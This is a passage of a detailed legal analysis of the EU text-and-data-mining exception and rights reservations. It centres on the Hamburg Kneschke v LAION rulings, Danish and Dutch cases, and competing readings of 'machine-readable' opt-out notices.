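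A sentence in a website's terms, such as "You may not mine this site", can be a contract term for a subscriber who clicked "I agree" and also a reservation of rights against people who have no contract with the site. A crawler fetches a public page without clicking "I agree", and it is doubtful whether its operator has entered into any contract. The sentence is effective against that operator only if it meets the conditions of Article 4(3).

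A contract can still bind a subscriber when the reservation is invalid. If a news archive's terms prohibit mining, but not in a form that counts as a reservation, a subscriber who mines the archive for a commercial product breaks the contract, and the publisher can sue for damages or close the account. Article 7 does not protect the subscriber, because the mining is not research. Someone who lawfully finds the same news story on an open page, and has not agreed to the terms, can rely on the exception.

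The form of the reservation may matter less for closed services, because recital 18 requires machine-readable means only for publicly available content. Gauci suggests that a statement in plain words should be enough for material behind access controls, where readers have to deal with the publisher to get in. The proposal is sensible, although the German statute has no separate rule for closed services.

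### Existing copies, new copies and trained models

A reservation counts only if it was in place when the work was copied. A miner has to be able to tell at that point whether the exception applies, and nobody could rely on the exception if later reservations applied retroactively. The Hamburg appeal court therefore considered the situation in the second half of 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture.

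The judges applied this to technology as well as to the notice. LG Hamburg had already reasoned that whether a natural-language notice is machine-readable depends on what software can do at the time of the use. A plain sentence published in 2020 could therefore have no effect in 2021 and become a valid reservation some years later with the same wording. A notice can also predate the law. LAION argued that the agency's notice, online since at least January 2021, could not be a reservation under a provision that was not yet in force. LG Hamburg replied that whoever writes a notice need not have a particular statute in mind. The Federal Court of Justice can still correct any of this, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports that it will rule on 17 December.

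CMS explains that the miner has to prove that there was no valid reservation, but the rightholder must first set out that a notice existed, what it looked like and, where necessary, why it was machine-readable. Because the date of the reservation also matters, both sides need dated records.

A later reservation does not make an earlier copy unlawful. Paragraph 2 lets the miner keep copies for as long as mining requires, and it does not end that permission when the rightholder objects. Because copyright restricts copying, not analysis, the miner may still have a lawful use for the file after the reservation, although a rightholder might argue that a copy can no longer be necessary for mining once mining is reserved.

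Software rarely analyses a file without copying it again. According to the Munich judgment, Suno converted the recordings it had collected, made spectrograms (images of the sound) from them, built separate datasets for training and testing, and kept backups. A developer who repeats such steps for a new model makes new reproductions, and each needs its own legal basis. Article 4 no longer provides one if the rightholder has reserved the use in the meantime.

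Developers can object that the right to keep copies for mining would be of little use without the right to make the technical copies that mining involves. The objection has some force while a project is still running. But accepting it for a new model trained years later would favour developers who kept the files. They would never have to check the website for a new reservation, while a developer who kept only a list of links would have to return to the site and would find the reservation.

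Loading a stored file into a computer's memory is the hardest case. The older exception for temporary copies might cover it, since the copy can disappear within moments. But LG Hamburg applied this exception strictly. It refused to treat LAION's downloads as transient even if, as LAION claimed, its software deleted them automatically, partly because LAION had deliberately programmed the deletion. A court could distinguish a copy in memory from a download, but developers cannot rely on that.

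A new reservation does not affect a model that has already been trained, but it still affects the data used to train later models. Copyright owners told the US Copyright Office that an opt-out would be impossible to use once training had taken place, which is true only of existing models. If the Munich judges are right, rightholders do not need a reservation for works that a model has memorised.

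### One photograph, four dates

A photographer publishes a picture on her website in 2020, without any notice. In 2022 a company downloads it to train an image generator. In 2023 she adds a valid rights reservation. In 2025 the company copies the picture again for a new version of its model. All the copying takes place in Germany, and the company is not a research organisation.

In 2020 the general mining exception did not yet exist in German law, so her silence did not permit companies to mine the picture. The exception took effect on 7 June 2021. Under Article 26, the European Union directive applies to all works that copyright still protected on that date, including hers. From then on, companies could mine the picture unless she objected.

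The 2022 download was therefore lawful, and the 2023 reservation does not change that. She cannot claim damages for the download or demand that the company withdraw the model it trained on the photograph, unless the model can reproduce the photograph. The company may keep the file as long as mining requires it, and must then delete it.

If the company downloads the picture from her website again in 2025, it infringes her copyright unless it has a licence. If it instead copies its 2022 file into a new training dataset, the answer is less certain, but the better view is that it also needs her permission, because this is a new reproduction made after she reserved her rights. The company would have its best defence if it found the picture in 2025 on the site of a newspaper that had licensed it and published it without a notice. She would then have to argue that her reservation covers the work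 wherever it appears, and the company might well succeed in replying that no crawler could have found the reservation there.

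## The Hamburg LAION case

Hamburg's courts have examined the validity of online reservations in more detail than any other courts, in a lawsuit that the stock photographer Robert Kneschke brought against LAION. According to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024), Kneschke discovered "heaps" of his photographs in one of LAION's image repositories in April 2023 and asked the association to remove them. LAION replied that it held no copies and only maintained a database of links to publicly available images. However, LAION had to download each picture once to build the database, and Kneschke sued over that download.

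### The photograph and the notice

LAION held its founding meeting on 7 July 2021 and built the dataset in the second half of that year. It took the image addresses and descriptions from the archive of Common Crawl, an American foundation that has been collecting web pages since 2008. It used an existing AI model to compare each picture with its description.

Kneschke's picture came from the website of a stock agency that sold licences for it. Anyone could view a watermarked preview, while only buyers received the clean version. Kneschke first based his claim on the clean version, but LAION had downloaded the preview. That made lawful access easy to establish, because the agency itself had put the preview on the open web, more or less as an advertisement. LG Hamburg held that copying the preview still interfered with Kneschke's rights, despite the watermark.

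The agency banned bots in item 18 of an English list of restrictions on a separate page of the site. LAION's software requested only the image file, so it would have had to search for that page to find the ban.

Kneschke asked for an injunction to stop LAION from copying the photograph for AI training datasets in the way it had for this one. German courts usually base such an order on a past infringement, which leads them to presume that the defendant may infringe again. The case therefore depends on whether the download was lawful in 2021, even though the order would govern LAION's future conduct.

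LAION admitted downloading the picture once. It relied on the exception for temporary copies, both mining exceptions, and consent, which it inferred from the picture's presence online. It also disputed that Kneschke had taken the picture and argued that a photographer who earns money with AI-generated images has no legitimate interest in such a lawsuit. The judges inspected the raw data on Kneschke's laptop and accepted that the photograph was his.

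### First instance: research, and a remark about notices

LG Hamburg dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. Pesch (2025), in *The case of LAION*, describes the judgment as the first German, and probably the first European, court decision on mining for machine learning, and notes that it concerns only the preparation of datasets.

The judges decided the case on the research exception. They defined research as the methodical pursuit of new knowledge, including the collection of data for later analysis, so it was enough that LAION gave researchers its dataset free of charge. Kneschke objected that companies backed the association. He pointed to two members who worked for one company, and to a chat from September 2021 in which a co-founder seemed willing to give a financial backer early access to data in return for $5,000. The judges saw no evidence that any company had a decisive influence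 over LAION.

The judges dismissed the claim under the research exception, so they did not have to decide whether Article 4 applied. They still discussed it at length, using cautious phrases such as *einiges spricht dafür* ("there is something to be said for it"). Other courts do not have to follow such remarks, so their influence depends on the reasoning behind them.

Kneschke argued that collecting pictures for AI training is not mining, because mining uncovers information hidden in data, whereas AI training exploits the creative content of works and leads to products that compete with them. The judges doubted that anyone can separate the hidden information in a digitised work from its creative content. They also treated making a dataset, training a model and generating new pictures as distinct activities. Only the dataset was in dispute, and LAION had compared pictures with their captions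 to look for a correlation, which the statutory definition of mining expressly mentions. When someone compiles a dataset, nobody knows whether the training will succeed or what the model will be able to produce. The judges concluded that a general intention to generate pictures later cannot make the dataset unlawful. Otherwise hardly any mining would be lawful, because its results might always be used for training.

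This reasoning fits LAION, which released its dataset to the public and had no control over what others did with it. It is less convincing for a company that collects pictures for an image generator it has already designed, because that company knows fairly well what the consequences will be.

The July 2024 hearing mainly concerned the form of the notice, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Machine readable or not* (2024). LAION suggested that a reservation must use a specific standardised format. In its written pleadings, it argued that software can process a reservation only if someone has encoded the information, or at least that the text must contain keywords such as "data mining". Kneschke argued that the legal requirements for a notice are no stricter for machines than for people, and that this notice was in printed type. As a fallback, he argued that software could recognise the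 notice, and named the tool WebOpt-Out.

LG Hamburg interpreted "machine-readable" as "machine-understandable", which was neither side's position. The judges reasoned that software must be able to understand what the notice says, because the German legislature wanted crawlers to be able to query reservations automatically. They were inclined to accept a notice in natural language alone, as long as the technology available at the time of the copying could understand it. They acknowledged that most scholars disagreed. They counted LAION's own lawyers among the apparent supporters of their view, but knew the lawyers' article only from another scholar's account.

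The judges based their view partly on the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to identify reservations, including by "state-of-the-art technologies". They had no doubt that these include AI systems that understand text. The provision gives their view only limited support, because it dates from 2024, three years after the download. It also concerns how providers should look for reservations made under Article 4(3), not which reservations are valid.

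The judges also considered it contradictory to let developers copy texts to build ever better language models without expecting them to use existing models to read a notice. This is a strong argument against a company that builds language models, but Article 4 is open to everyone, including a small firm that counts certain words in product reviews and has no language model of its own.

The judges then dealt with two objections from legal scholars. Some had cited another 2019 EU directive, on public-sector information, under which data is "machine-readable" only if software can easily recognise it. The judges doubted that this definition carries over, because the public-sector directive places duties only on public bodies, whereas Article 4(3) has to balance miners' interest in simple and legally safe mining against rightholders' interest in simple and effective protection. Counting only the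 format that is easiest for miners would tip the balance entirely in their favour.

Hamann had objected that the approach is circular because software that analyses a notice is itself mining, so a miner would need the exception to find out whether the exception applies. The judges answered that copyright restricts copying, not analysis. A crawler that checks a page for a notice can work using only fleeting copies, which the exception for temporary copies allows.

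The judges noticed that Kneschke had shown only that suitable tools existed in 2023, not in 2021. But LAION's own software had to process the meaning of captions in 2021 to compare them with pictures, and the judges thought this suggested that LAION could also have processed the notice. This inference is doubtful, because a program that estimates how well the words "dog on a beach" fit a photograph cannot necessarily work out that a ban on "indexing, scraping or caching" covers copying for mining.

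### The appeal ruling

Hamburg's Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, identifies two material differences from the first judgment: the appeal judges held that Article 4 covers the download and found that the notice was not machine-readable. The two courts agreed on most other points.

| Question | Regional Court, 2024 | Higher Regional Court, 2025 |
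|---|---|---|
| Is checking a picture against its caption mining? | Yes | Yes |
| Is training a generative model mining? | Left open | Left open |
| Can Kneschke rely on the agency's notice? | Probably | Yes |
| Was the notice machine-readable in 2021? | Probably | Kneschke had not shown it |
| Does Article 4 cover the download? | Doubtful, left open | Yes |
| Does the research exception cover it? | Yes | Yes |

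According to CMS, the appeal judges reasoned that "correlation" also means a mutual relationship, so a picture and a caption that match are correlated. Even if that were wrong, the match would be another kind of information, which the definition of mining also allows. The judges refused to read the exception so narrowly as to exclude preparations for AI training. Because comparing pictures with captions was itself mining, it made no difference to them whether the later training of generative models would be mining too.

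Some commentary goes further than the ruling. The title of Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted* suggests that the court approved training, and Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2* says the court assumed that the exception covers training in principle. According to the Federal Court of Justice's summary of the ruling, which CEPIC published in English, whether the exception covers training was irrelevant to the appeal court's reasoning. LAION had used the photograph as input to a model that someone else had already trained.

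The agency's notice partly helped Kneschke. The judges let him rely on it because a photographer who sells pictures through a stock provider agrees that the provider's terms will govern their distribution. In the first instance, LAION had pointed to an email of February 2023 in which Kneschke wrote that he had neither the expertise nor the money to declare a reservation. His own ability to declare one matters little if the agency's notice counts as his.

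The notice then had to be machine-readable, which the judges took to require two things: software must be able to capture the text, and it must be able to interpret the text so that an automated process leaves out the reserved content. The agency's notice met the capture requirement because it appeared in both the terms of use and the website's source code, but it failed the interpretation requirement. Keller, in his Open Future analysis, sums up the test as whether the notice is machine-actionable.

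To respect the notice in 2021, LAION's software would have had to find the agency's terms from the image's address, pick item 18 out of a list of restrictions, conclude that a ban on automated downloading covered LAION's comparison, and exclude the agency's pictures, all without human review. Finding and storing the page would have been ordinary work for a crawler, but the judges were not satisfied that software could have concluded that the ban applied, especially from a notice that did not mention mining.

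The judges did not require a particular format, and Freshfields reports that they treated "machine-readable" as technology-neutral. LAION had argued on appeal that a reservation should count only if software can find, understand and correctly classify it without any risk of error, which in its view requires agreed "technical parameters". The court's test requires the automated result that LAION described but does not prescribe how rightholders and miners achieve it. A notice in ordinary prose can therefore qualify once software can act on it.

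The test comes largely from the German legislature's explanatory memorandum to the 2021 reform. According to the memorandum, the rule is meant to let rightholders prohibit mining and to let miners process online content automatically. A notice that a person has to interpret achieves the first purpose but defeats the second. LG Hamburg had relied on a different passage of the same memorandum, under which a reservation must be appropriate to the automated processes of mining. The court did not take "appropriate" to mean as simple as possible, so it accepted some extra effort for the miner.

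A national memorandum is a fairly weak basis for interpreting a term of EU law. As Keller notes, the directive's recitals contain no equivalent justification, and the Court of Justice doesn't have to follow the German legislature's views. Keller still considers the appeal court's reading consistent with the directive, since a machine-readability requirement makes sense only if it lets software process reservations automatically. Recital 18's mention of terms and conditions makes that reading harder to accept without qualification.

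The appeal judges also applied the three-step test. They saw no conflict with normal exploitation because the comparison took place entirely inside LAION. In weighing the parties' interests, they counted in LAION's favour that it does not operate commercially and that a valid reservation could have prevented the use. The second point is hard on Kneschke, because his agency had tried to keep bots out and he could not edit its website to express the ban in a better form. According to heise's *AI Training*, the court attributed the lack of payment to the legislature's decision to exempt such uses from remuneration.

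The judges also confirmed that the research exception covered the download. According to the court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), they classed the creation of the dataset as applied research. The ruling therefore rests on two independent grounds, and Kneschke has to defeat both to win.

### Who has to prove what

German civil courts distinguish between asserting facts and proving them. A party must first describe the facts that support its position. If the other side disputes them, someone has to produce evidence, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the party with the burden of proof loses.

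Under the appeal ruling, the miner bears the burden of proof for Article 4, but the rightholder must first give details of the notice. German lawyers call this duty a secondary burden of presentation. It exists because it is hard to prove that a notice does not exist, especially when it could be anywhere on someone else's website. If the rightholder does not give these details, the court accepts the miner's assertion without further evidence.

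Kneschke could give the exact wording of the notice, the page it was on and a date by which it was already online, but he could not describe software that understood such notices in late 2021. The appeal judges pointed out that generative AI systems that could do so came out only at the end of 2022. That date is a rough marker, since models that could sort short texts by topic existed earlier, and evidence about them might have helped him.

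The ruling is less clear about what would happen if both sides brought such evidence. CMS reports that Kneschke had neither set out nor proved that the technology existed, which suggests that he had the burden of proof. If LAION had it, Kneschke would only have had to set out the facts in enough detail, and LAION would then have had to refute them. The Federal Court of Justice's summary says, in CEPIC's translation, that he "has not demonstrated" the point, which fits either version. The difference would matter if two experts disagreed about whether the crawlers of 2024 could reliably interpret a certain notice, and the judge could not decide between them. The photographer would then win if the miner had the burden of proof, but the miner would win on CMS's wording.

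There are reasons for either allocation. The rightholder chooses the form of the notice and could have used one that software handles easily. But the miner knows its own software, and a photographer cannot find out what a developer's crawler could interpret several years ago. A court could address this by requiring the miner to disclose what tools it had. LG Hamburg did something similar when it drew conclusions from LAION's description of its caption software.

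LG Hamburg read the German statute to mean that, when a miner relies on the research exception, a rightholder who claims that a company controls the research organisation must prove it. Kneschke knew about LAION's finances mostly from interviews and chat messages, which were not enough to prove control.

### Why the ruling settles 2021 and not today

Both Hamburg courts judged the notice by the technology available when LAION downloaded the picture in 2021, but they disagreed about what software could do then.

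The same notice can therefore fail against one copy of a picture and succeed against a later one. In 2021, LAION downloaded a preview from an agency site whose terms prohibited automated access. Under the appeal ruling, that copy was lawful under Article 4. If a company takes the address from LAION's dataset in 2026 and downloads the same preview under the same terms, the ruling does not decide its case. A court would have to ask what software could do in 2026, when language models could easily interpret such terms. Keller doubts that a court would reach the Hamburg result even for copying in 2025.

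The release of ChatGPT did not necessarily make every natural-language notice valid. The appeal court's test concerns an automated process that excludes the reserved content. A chatbot that understands a pasted paragraph does not by itself find a website's terms or remove that site's pictures from a download queue. Somebody first had to connect these functions, at a cost acceptable for very large collections. Whether and when that happened is a question of evidence, and the answer could differ between text crawlers and image crawlers.

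The ruling also doesn't settle whose technology determines whether a notice is machine-readable. LG Hamburg asked whether suitable systems were available in 2021 "to the defendant in particular", which suggests that a miner's own capabilities matter. If so, a leading AI company might have to respect a notice that a small firm could ignore on the same day. An objective standard, such as what a typical crawler operator could do, would avoid that result and be easier for a photographer to prove. But it would let the most capable developers ignore some notices that their own systems can understand.

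The appeal ruling helps developers who copied works in 2021, because under its reasoning many natural-language notices from that period probably have no effect. However, the ruling is not final, binds only Kneschke and LAION, and applies the German statute, which makes machine-readability a strict condition. It also does not invalidate notices that crawlers could already process in 2021.

### The Federal Court of Justice

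heise reports that the Higher Regional Court allowed a further appeal because the legal questions are of fundamental importance, and that Kneschke has appealed. The case (I ZR 281/25) is now before the Federal Court of Justice's First Civil Senate, which handles copyright.

The senate heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute as *Datensatz für KI-Training*, presiding judge Thomas Koch stressed that the case concerned only the dataset, not later training. He confirmed that the download was a reproduction, which left the question of whether an exception justified it.

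Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not been mining at all, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining, since it shows whether the picture and text match. The German statute's wording favours LAION, because it defines mining as the analysis of "one or more" works. Kneschke's argument would also have the odd consequence that a miner could lose the exception by processing a huge collection item by item, as LAION did in making billions of comparisons.

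Koch explained that the Federal Court must refer any open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice, but AFP reported that it was still undecided whether the senate would do so. Six days later, Preiss (2026) wrote in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the Federal Court was "poised to send" the case to Luxembourg with questions on mining, machine-readable opt-outs and research exemptions. This is a journalist's expectation, and the court had not announced a referral at the hearing. But it is plausible, because a court of last instance may answer a question of EU law itself only if the answer is clear or the Court of Justice has already given it. The two Hamburg courts disagreed about the notice, and Dutch and Danish judges have also taken different approaches to the form of a reservation.

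The Court of Justice might not answer the question about notices. If the research exception covers LAION's download, Kneschke loses whether or not the notice was machine-readable, and that question becomes hypothetical. Szpunar advised the court to reject the training questions in *Like Company v Google* on similar grounds. The Federal Court could avoid the problem by explaining why it doubts that the research exception applies, and the research questions that Preiss mentions suggest it may do so. Even then, the Court of Justice might answer the research question first and find that it doesn't need to decide anything else.

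The Federal Court could also rule without a referral. If it upheld the dismissal on the research exception alone, the ground LG Hamburg relied on, it would neither endorse nor overturn the appeal court's test for notices. A ruling on Article 4 would probably have to define "machine-readable". The finding about the technology of 2021 is harder to challenge, because the Federal Court reviews the law and normally accepts the appeal court's findings of fact. Kneschke's best argument against it may be that the appeal court allocated the burden of proof wrongly. If that argument succeeded and he also defeated the research exception, the Federal Court could send the case back to Hamburg for further evidence.

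Zeitgeistish reports a decision date of 17 December. That date is less certain than the hearing itself, because the report does not come from the court, which said at the hearing only that it would announce a date later. If the senate refers the case, its decision will be an order with questions for the Court of Justice, not a judgment on Kneschke's claim. He would then have to wait for the answer from Luxembourg and another ruling in Karlsruhe. The Hungarian reference in *Like Company*, which the Court of Justice registered in 2025, had reached the Advocate General's opinion by November 2026.

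## Three readings of "machine-readable" tested on hard cases

The directive does not define "machine-readable", and lawyers use the term in three senses.

- On the capture reading, a reservation is machine-readable if software can pick up its words as digital text. An ordinary sentence on a web page qualifies.
- On the comprehension reading, software must also be able to work out correctly what the words mean. Whether a sentence qualifies depends on the software available, including language models.
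- On the format reading, the reservation must use a format and a vocabulary that crawlers already know, so that a crawler can obey it without interpreting anything. An ordinary sentence never qualifies.

LG Hamburg's remarks in the LAION case followed the comprehension reading. The appeal court also required that an automated process be able to exclude the reserved content, which comes closer to the format reading, but it did not prescribe a format. The Court of Justice may have to choose between these readings if the case reaches it.

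### Website terms in recital 18

The best textual argument that prose notices can be machine-readable comes from recital 18, which lists a website's terms and conditions as an example of machine-readable means. Website terms were nearly always prose when the legislature adopted the directive, and they still are. If prose can never be machine-readable, one of the recital's two examples would rarely qualify, and legislators do not usually choose examples that fail to meet their own requirement.

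Opponents can reply that terms count only when they are in machine-readable form. Such terms existed before 2019. For example, Creative Commons, the non-profit behind widely used open licences, publishes its licences both as legal text and as code that software can process. On this view, the recital specifies where rightholders may put a reservation but does not relax the required form.

The recital also says that a contract or a unilateral declaration is enough for works that are not online. A ban in a website's terms is also a unilateral declaration. If appearing on a website were enough to make such a declaration machine-readable, the legislature would have had little reason to distinguish works that are online from those that are not.

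Opponents have more trouble with the relation between the recital and the article. The stricter rule for online works comes from the recital, so anyone who insists on machine-readability under the directive cannot easily dismiss the recital's examples as loose drafting. The article alone would accept any "appropriate" reservation, which might include prose terms. The German statute makes machine-readability binding, but German courts have to interpret it in line with the directive, so the recital matters there too.

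Recital 18 thus makes it hard to exclude prose permanently. It does not show that all prose qualifies.

### Any text that software can capture

On the capture reading, a file is machine-readable if a program can load its characters, whether or not the program understands them. Supporters can add that the legislature could have written "standardised" if it had wanted more. This reading also makes the right to object easy to use, since a rightholder only has to publish a sentence. The miner has to find and read it, which rightholders may think fair because the miner profits from the copying.

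The Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court adopted this approach in *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S*, decided on 22 October 2025. BoligPortal runs a rental housing portal, and ReData sells property data. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *BoligPortal v. ReData*, ReData had collected eight items of data, including rents and energy labels, through BoligPortal's API, an interface that lets programs fetch data without loading the web pages. BoligPortal had planted twelve adverts with invented details, which soon appeared on ReData's platform.

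The claim concerned BoligPortal's database right. Article 4 limits that right too, so ReData could rely on the mining exception unless BoligPortal had opted out. The website's footer linked to a data and privacy policy that prohibited data mining, scraping and crawling, but its robots.txt file allowed every bot. BoligPortal said that it wanted search engines to index the site and that it could not have blocked ReData's bot without knowing its name. The second explanation is only partly right, because a robots.txt file can exclude all bots except named ones, such as those of search engines.

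The judges granted a preliminary injunction. They considered the policy machine-readable because it was available through the footer link in HTML, the standard code for web pages. Keller observes in his Open Future analysis that this effectively equates public accessibility online with machine-readability.

His observation shows the main weakness of the capture reading, which is that the condition would exclude very little because almost everything on a website is digital text. A defender could answer that it still excludes a letter to the developer or a notice in a newspaper's printed edition. But that does little to help miners, whose software would collect words it could not act on.

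The argument about the effort of reading policies depends on who is mining. ReData took data from one portal over several years, and an employee could have read its policy in a few minutes. Someone collecting pictures from millions of sites cannot read every policy by hand. The capture reading therefore suits targeted scraping much better than web-wide crawling, but the directive applies the same rule to both.

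The Danish Eastern High Court lifted the injunction on 12 May 2026. According to the summary *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)*, it held that a machine must be able to interpret a notice so that "the automated processes typically used in scraping" recognise it and refrain from using the content. BoligPortal's policy did not meet this test. A further appeal is pending. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* reports that the judges referred to the Hamburg appeal ruling and to a Dutch ruling of 2024. Apart from LG Hamburg's non-binding remarks, the tracker lists no other ruling in favour of a prose notice.

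### Text that software can interpret

On the comprehension reading, text is machine-readable if software can understand it. "Read" has this sense in "I can't read Finnish", which people say even though they can usually see the letters. This reading also gives recital 18 a natural meaning, because ordinary website terms count once software can understand them. Rightholders can object in their own words, and miners can leave the checking to software. Miners bear most of the burden, but only once suitable software exists.

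This reading does not tie the law to any particular technology, and some opponents of prose notices accept that aim. Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* (2026) argues the technology industry's case and regards robots.txt as the only mature solution. But it also says that Article 4 uses broad wording on purpose, to avoid locking the law into technical protocols.

González Otero's *AI and copyright* raises the most serious objection, which is that a language model's interpretation is probabilistic, so nobody could verify compliance if the law relied on it. Two models may disagree about the same notice, and one model may change its answer after an update. That leaves the photographer unsure whether her sentence protects her and the developer unsure whether it may copy.

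Much of the uncertainty comes from vague notices, so rightholders can reduce it by writing clear ones. Developers can also record the text they found, the software they used and the result, so that a court could check how they reached their decision. The record would not make a wrong decision lawful. In Germany, it might help a developer against a claim for damages, which requires at least negligence, but not against an injunction, which requires no fault.

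The Danish appeal court also took a position on whose software counts, a question the Hamburg rulings left open. It considered what scrapers typically use, so a photographer does not have to investigate the defendant's own systems. The drawback is that crawler operators collectively control whether prose notices work. If most of them do not build software that looks for terms pages, such notices are ineffective, even if a language model could easily understand them. A court could avoid this by asking which software crawler operators can reasonably be expected to use.

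Szpunar remarks that website terms could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them, which leaves the same ambiguity. He could mean the crawlers that companies actually run or those they could build with current technology. The remark offers limited guidance because it belongs to the hypothetical part of his opinion, and the opinion has no separate heading for the form of a reservation.

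### Signals that need no interpretation

The format reading also has some support in ordinary usage. A passport's machine-readable zone is the block of characters at the foot of the photo page, where each item has a fixed position. Software can read the other text on that page too, but the term refers only to the part in the agreed format. On this reading, the metadata in recital 18 are the typical case, and website terms qualify only if they are expressed as code.

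The argument from purpose is that mining is automated, so the check for a reservation has to be automatic too. The format reading is also easy for miners to apply, since a crawler that knows where to look and what to look for needs no interpretation. Biga (2026) argues in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief with funding from Meta, that an opt-out system needs clear criteria for when a reservation is valid, which in practice means standardised signals. This is a good argument about how to design such a system, but a weaker one about what the directive means, since the directive mentions no standard.

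An Amsterdam case shows that a known format is not enough if the signal doesn't cover the miner in question. HowardsHome sent news alerts to companies and public institutions, with a link, a title, up to 150 characters of text and sometimes a thumbnail. It drew mainly on RSS feeds, which are lists of new articles that websites publish for software to fetch. TechnoLlama's *Can a Dutch case about RSS teach us anything about AI copyright* puts the volume at up to 30,000 links a day. The news publishers DPG Media, Mediahuis and NRC sued, and HowardsHome relied on the mining exception.

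The publishers pointed to a ban on automated searching in their robots.txt files. According to CMS's *DPG Media B.V., Mediahuis Nederland B.V., Mediahuis NRC B.V. v Knowledge Exchange*, HowardsHome disputed that the ban was in the programming language of robots.txt and argued that the files excluded only certain AI bots, namely GPTBot, ChatGPT-User, CCBot and anthropic-ai. On 30 October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court concluded that, given these objections, the publishers had not sufficiently substantiated that they had made an express reservation in machine-readable form.

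Keller understands the ruling to require that automated systems can detect and process a reservation in practice. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *DPG Media et al vs. HowardsHome* finds only minimal guidance in it, but infers that a reservation must identify the parties it targets. It doubts that this is practical, since publishers might have to list every AI bot. That inference probably goes too far. A robots.txt file can address all bots at once, so the publishers could have excluded HowardsHome without knowing its bot's name.

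HowardsHome's remark about programming language is also relevant to comments in a robots.txt file, which are lines for human readers that crawlers skip. A publisher who writes "no text and data mining" in a comment has put an ordinary sentence in a file that crawlers process, but has not given them a rule. Under the format reading, such a comment has no effect.

Hungary's Municipal Court of Appeals considered robots.txt on 3 December 2024, in a press publisher's case against a search engine. The publisher's file had allowed all search robots to crawl and index the site. The court described robots.txt as a machine-readable form in which the publisher could have objected to mining, but did not say it was the only one. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Third European Court Decision on the General Purpose TDM Exception Is Out* criticises the ruling, arguing that publishers who fear losing search traffic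 will not block crawlers and could lose their right to opt out of mining as a result.

A signal must also use words with an agreed meaning. The Disruptive Competition Project gives the example of files that contain legal terms, such as a duty to pay compensation, as structured data. Software can load such a file but can't decide from the duty whether to copy. The format reading therefore makes a rightholder's statutory right depend on an agreed vocabulary, and in December 2025 Keller reported that work on such a vocabulary had largely stalled.

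González Otero adds that robots.txt is no use to creators whose works circulate through marketplaces, email or messaging services, because they control no website. The best reply is that a prose notice doesn't help them much either. A notice on an illustrator's homepage doesn't follow her drawing to a marketplace, but a signal inside the file might, which is a reason to develop more formats. But until such formats exist and crawlers respect them, a strict format reading leaves some rightholders unable to exercise their right.

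The approach of the appeal courts in Hamburg and Copenhagen fits the directive better than any of the three readings in its pure form. It requires that the work be excluded automatically but does not limit how rightholders achieve this. Formatted signals are the safer choice under this approach, but prose could qualify if crawlers begin to process it routinely.

### Have language models made prose notices machine-readable?

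Supporters of prose notices argue that today's AI has made the objections to them outdated. In LexBlog's short version of the argument, modern systems understand natural language, so a ban in a website's terms is machine-readable.

1. A reservation is machine-readable if available software can interpret it correctly and leave the work out.
2. Current language models can tell whether a prose notice excludes mining.
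3. They can do so in the languages rightholders use.
4. A crawler can find the notice that applies to a given work.
5. The checks are affordable for collections of billions of pages.
6. Small developers can carry them out too.
7. Prose notices on the web are therefore machine-readable.

Premise 1 combines the comprehension reading with the Hamburg appeal court's requirement. Anyone who accepts the format reading will reject this premise. The Danish test is also stricter, because it depends on what scrapers typically recognise, so a language model's abilities are irrelevant if scrapers don't use one.

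**Accuracy.** Premise 2 is sound for a notice that says "we reserve the right to text and data mining under Article 4(3)". It is doubtful for "all rights reserved", but the problem there is the notice itself, because lawyers also disagree about its effect. The photo agency's general ban on automated programs in the LAION case falls between these extremes, as do terms that prohibit scraping "except for indexing". A developer that leaves out every work with an unclear notice will rarely infringe, but it will lose some material that it was entitled to copy.

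**Languages.** The EU has 24 official languages. A developer that collects Finnish text to teach a model Finnish can hardly claim that its software can't understand Finnish terms of use. Premise 3 is weaker for someone who collects only photographs and has no other use for a language model. It is also weaker for past copying, because early language models handled smaller languages less well.

The argument is weakest on how a crawler finds the notice. A language model can interpret a notice only after the crawler has fetched it, and crawlers often work from lists of addresses that lead straight to images. An image may be on a storage company's server, so its address does not reveal which website's terms apply. ReData took its data through an API, so its software did not need to load the page with the footer link. Developers can build a crawler that visits a site's home page and follows links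 with names such as "terms" or "legal notice", but it will still miss notices on pages they did not think to check.

**Cost.** Premise 5 depends on where a notice may appear. Suppose a developer draws on ten million websites, each with terms of 7,000 tokens (the word fragments used to bill for text). At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, a model could read all the terms for about $7,000. If a valid notice could appear on any page, the model would have to read the pages as well. For 5.85 billion pages, the number of pairs in LAION's dataset, with 1,000 tokens each, the same price gives about $585,000. A keyword search could reduce this cost by first discarding most pages, but fetching the terms and repeating the checks when they change would add to both figures. A large developer, at least, could therefore afford to check site-wide terms, but checking for notices scattered over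 individual pages could be much more expensive.

**Small developers.** González Otero warns of costs and entry barriers, but a small firm that mines 200 websites can use a language model to read their terms for almost nothing. Its main costs are programming and legal advice on doubtful answers. Firms with few staff and very large collections are in the hardest position, unless they can reuse checked lists of sites from someone else.

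The premises support only the conclusion that, in 2026, a prose notice can plausibly be machine-readable if it names mining, applies to the whole site and appears on a terms page that a crawler can find from the work's address. They do not support the argument's broader claim that prose notices in general are machine-readable, and they have little bearing on copying done before capable language models became widely available. According to LexBlog, the EU Intellectual Property Office cautions that natural-language reservations may be legally sufficient but are not always the most effective method.

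### Five notices and one variant

The readings give different results when a developer crawls many websites in 2026. The table shows whether each notice is machine-readable, not whether it meets the directive's other conditions. The last row is a variant of the fifth notice, written as a robots.txt rule.

| Notice | Capture reading | Comprehension reading | Format reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| English terms page that prohibits mining | Yes | Probably | No |
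| The same page in Finnish | Yes | Probably | No |
| Ban on mining inside an image | Doubtful | Possibly | No |
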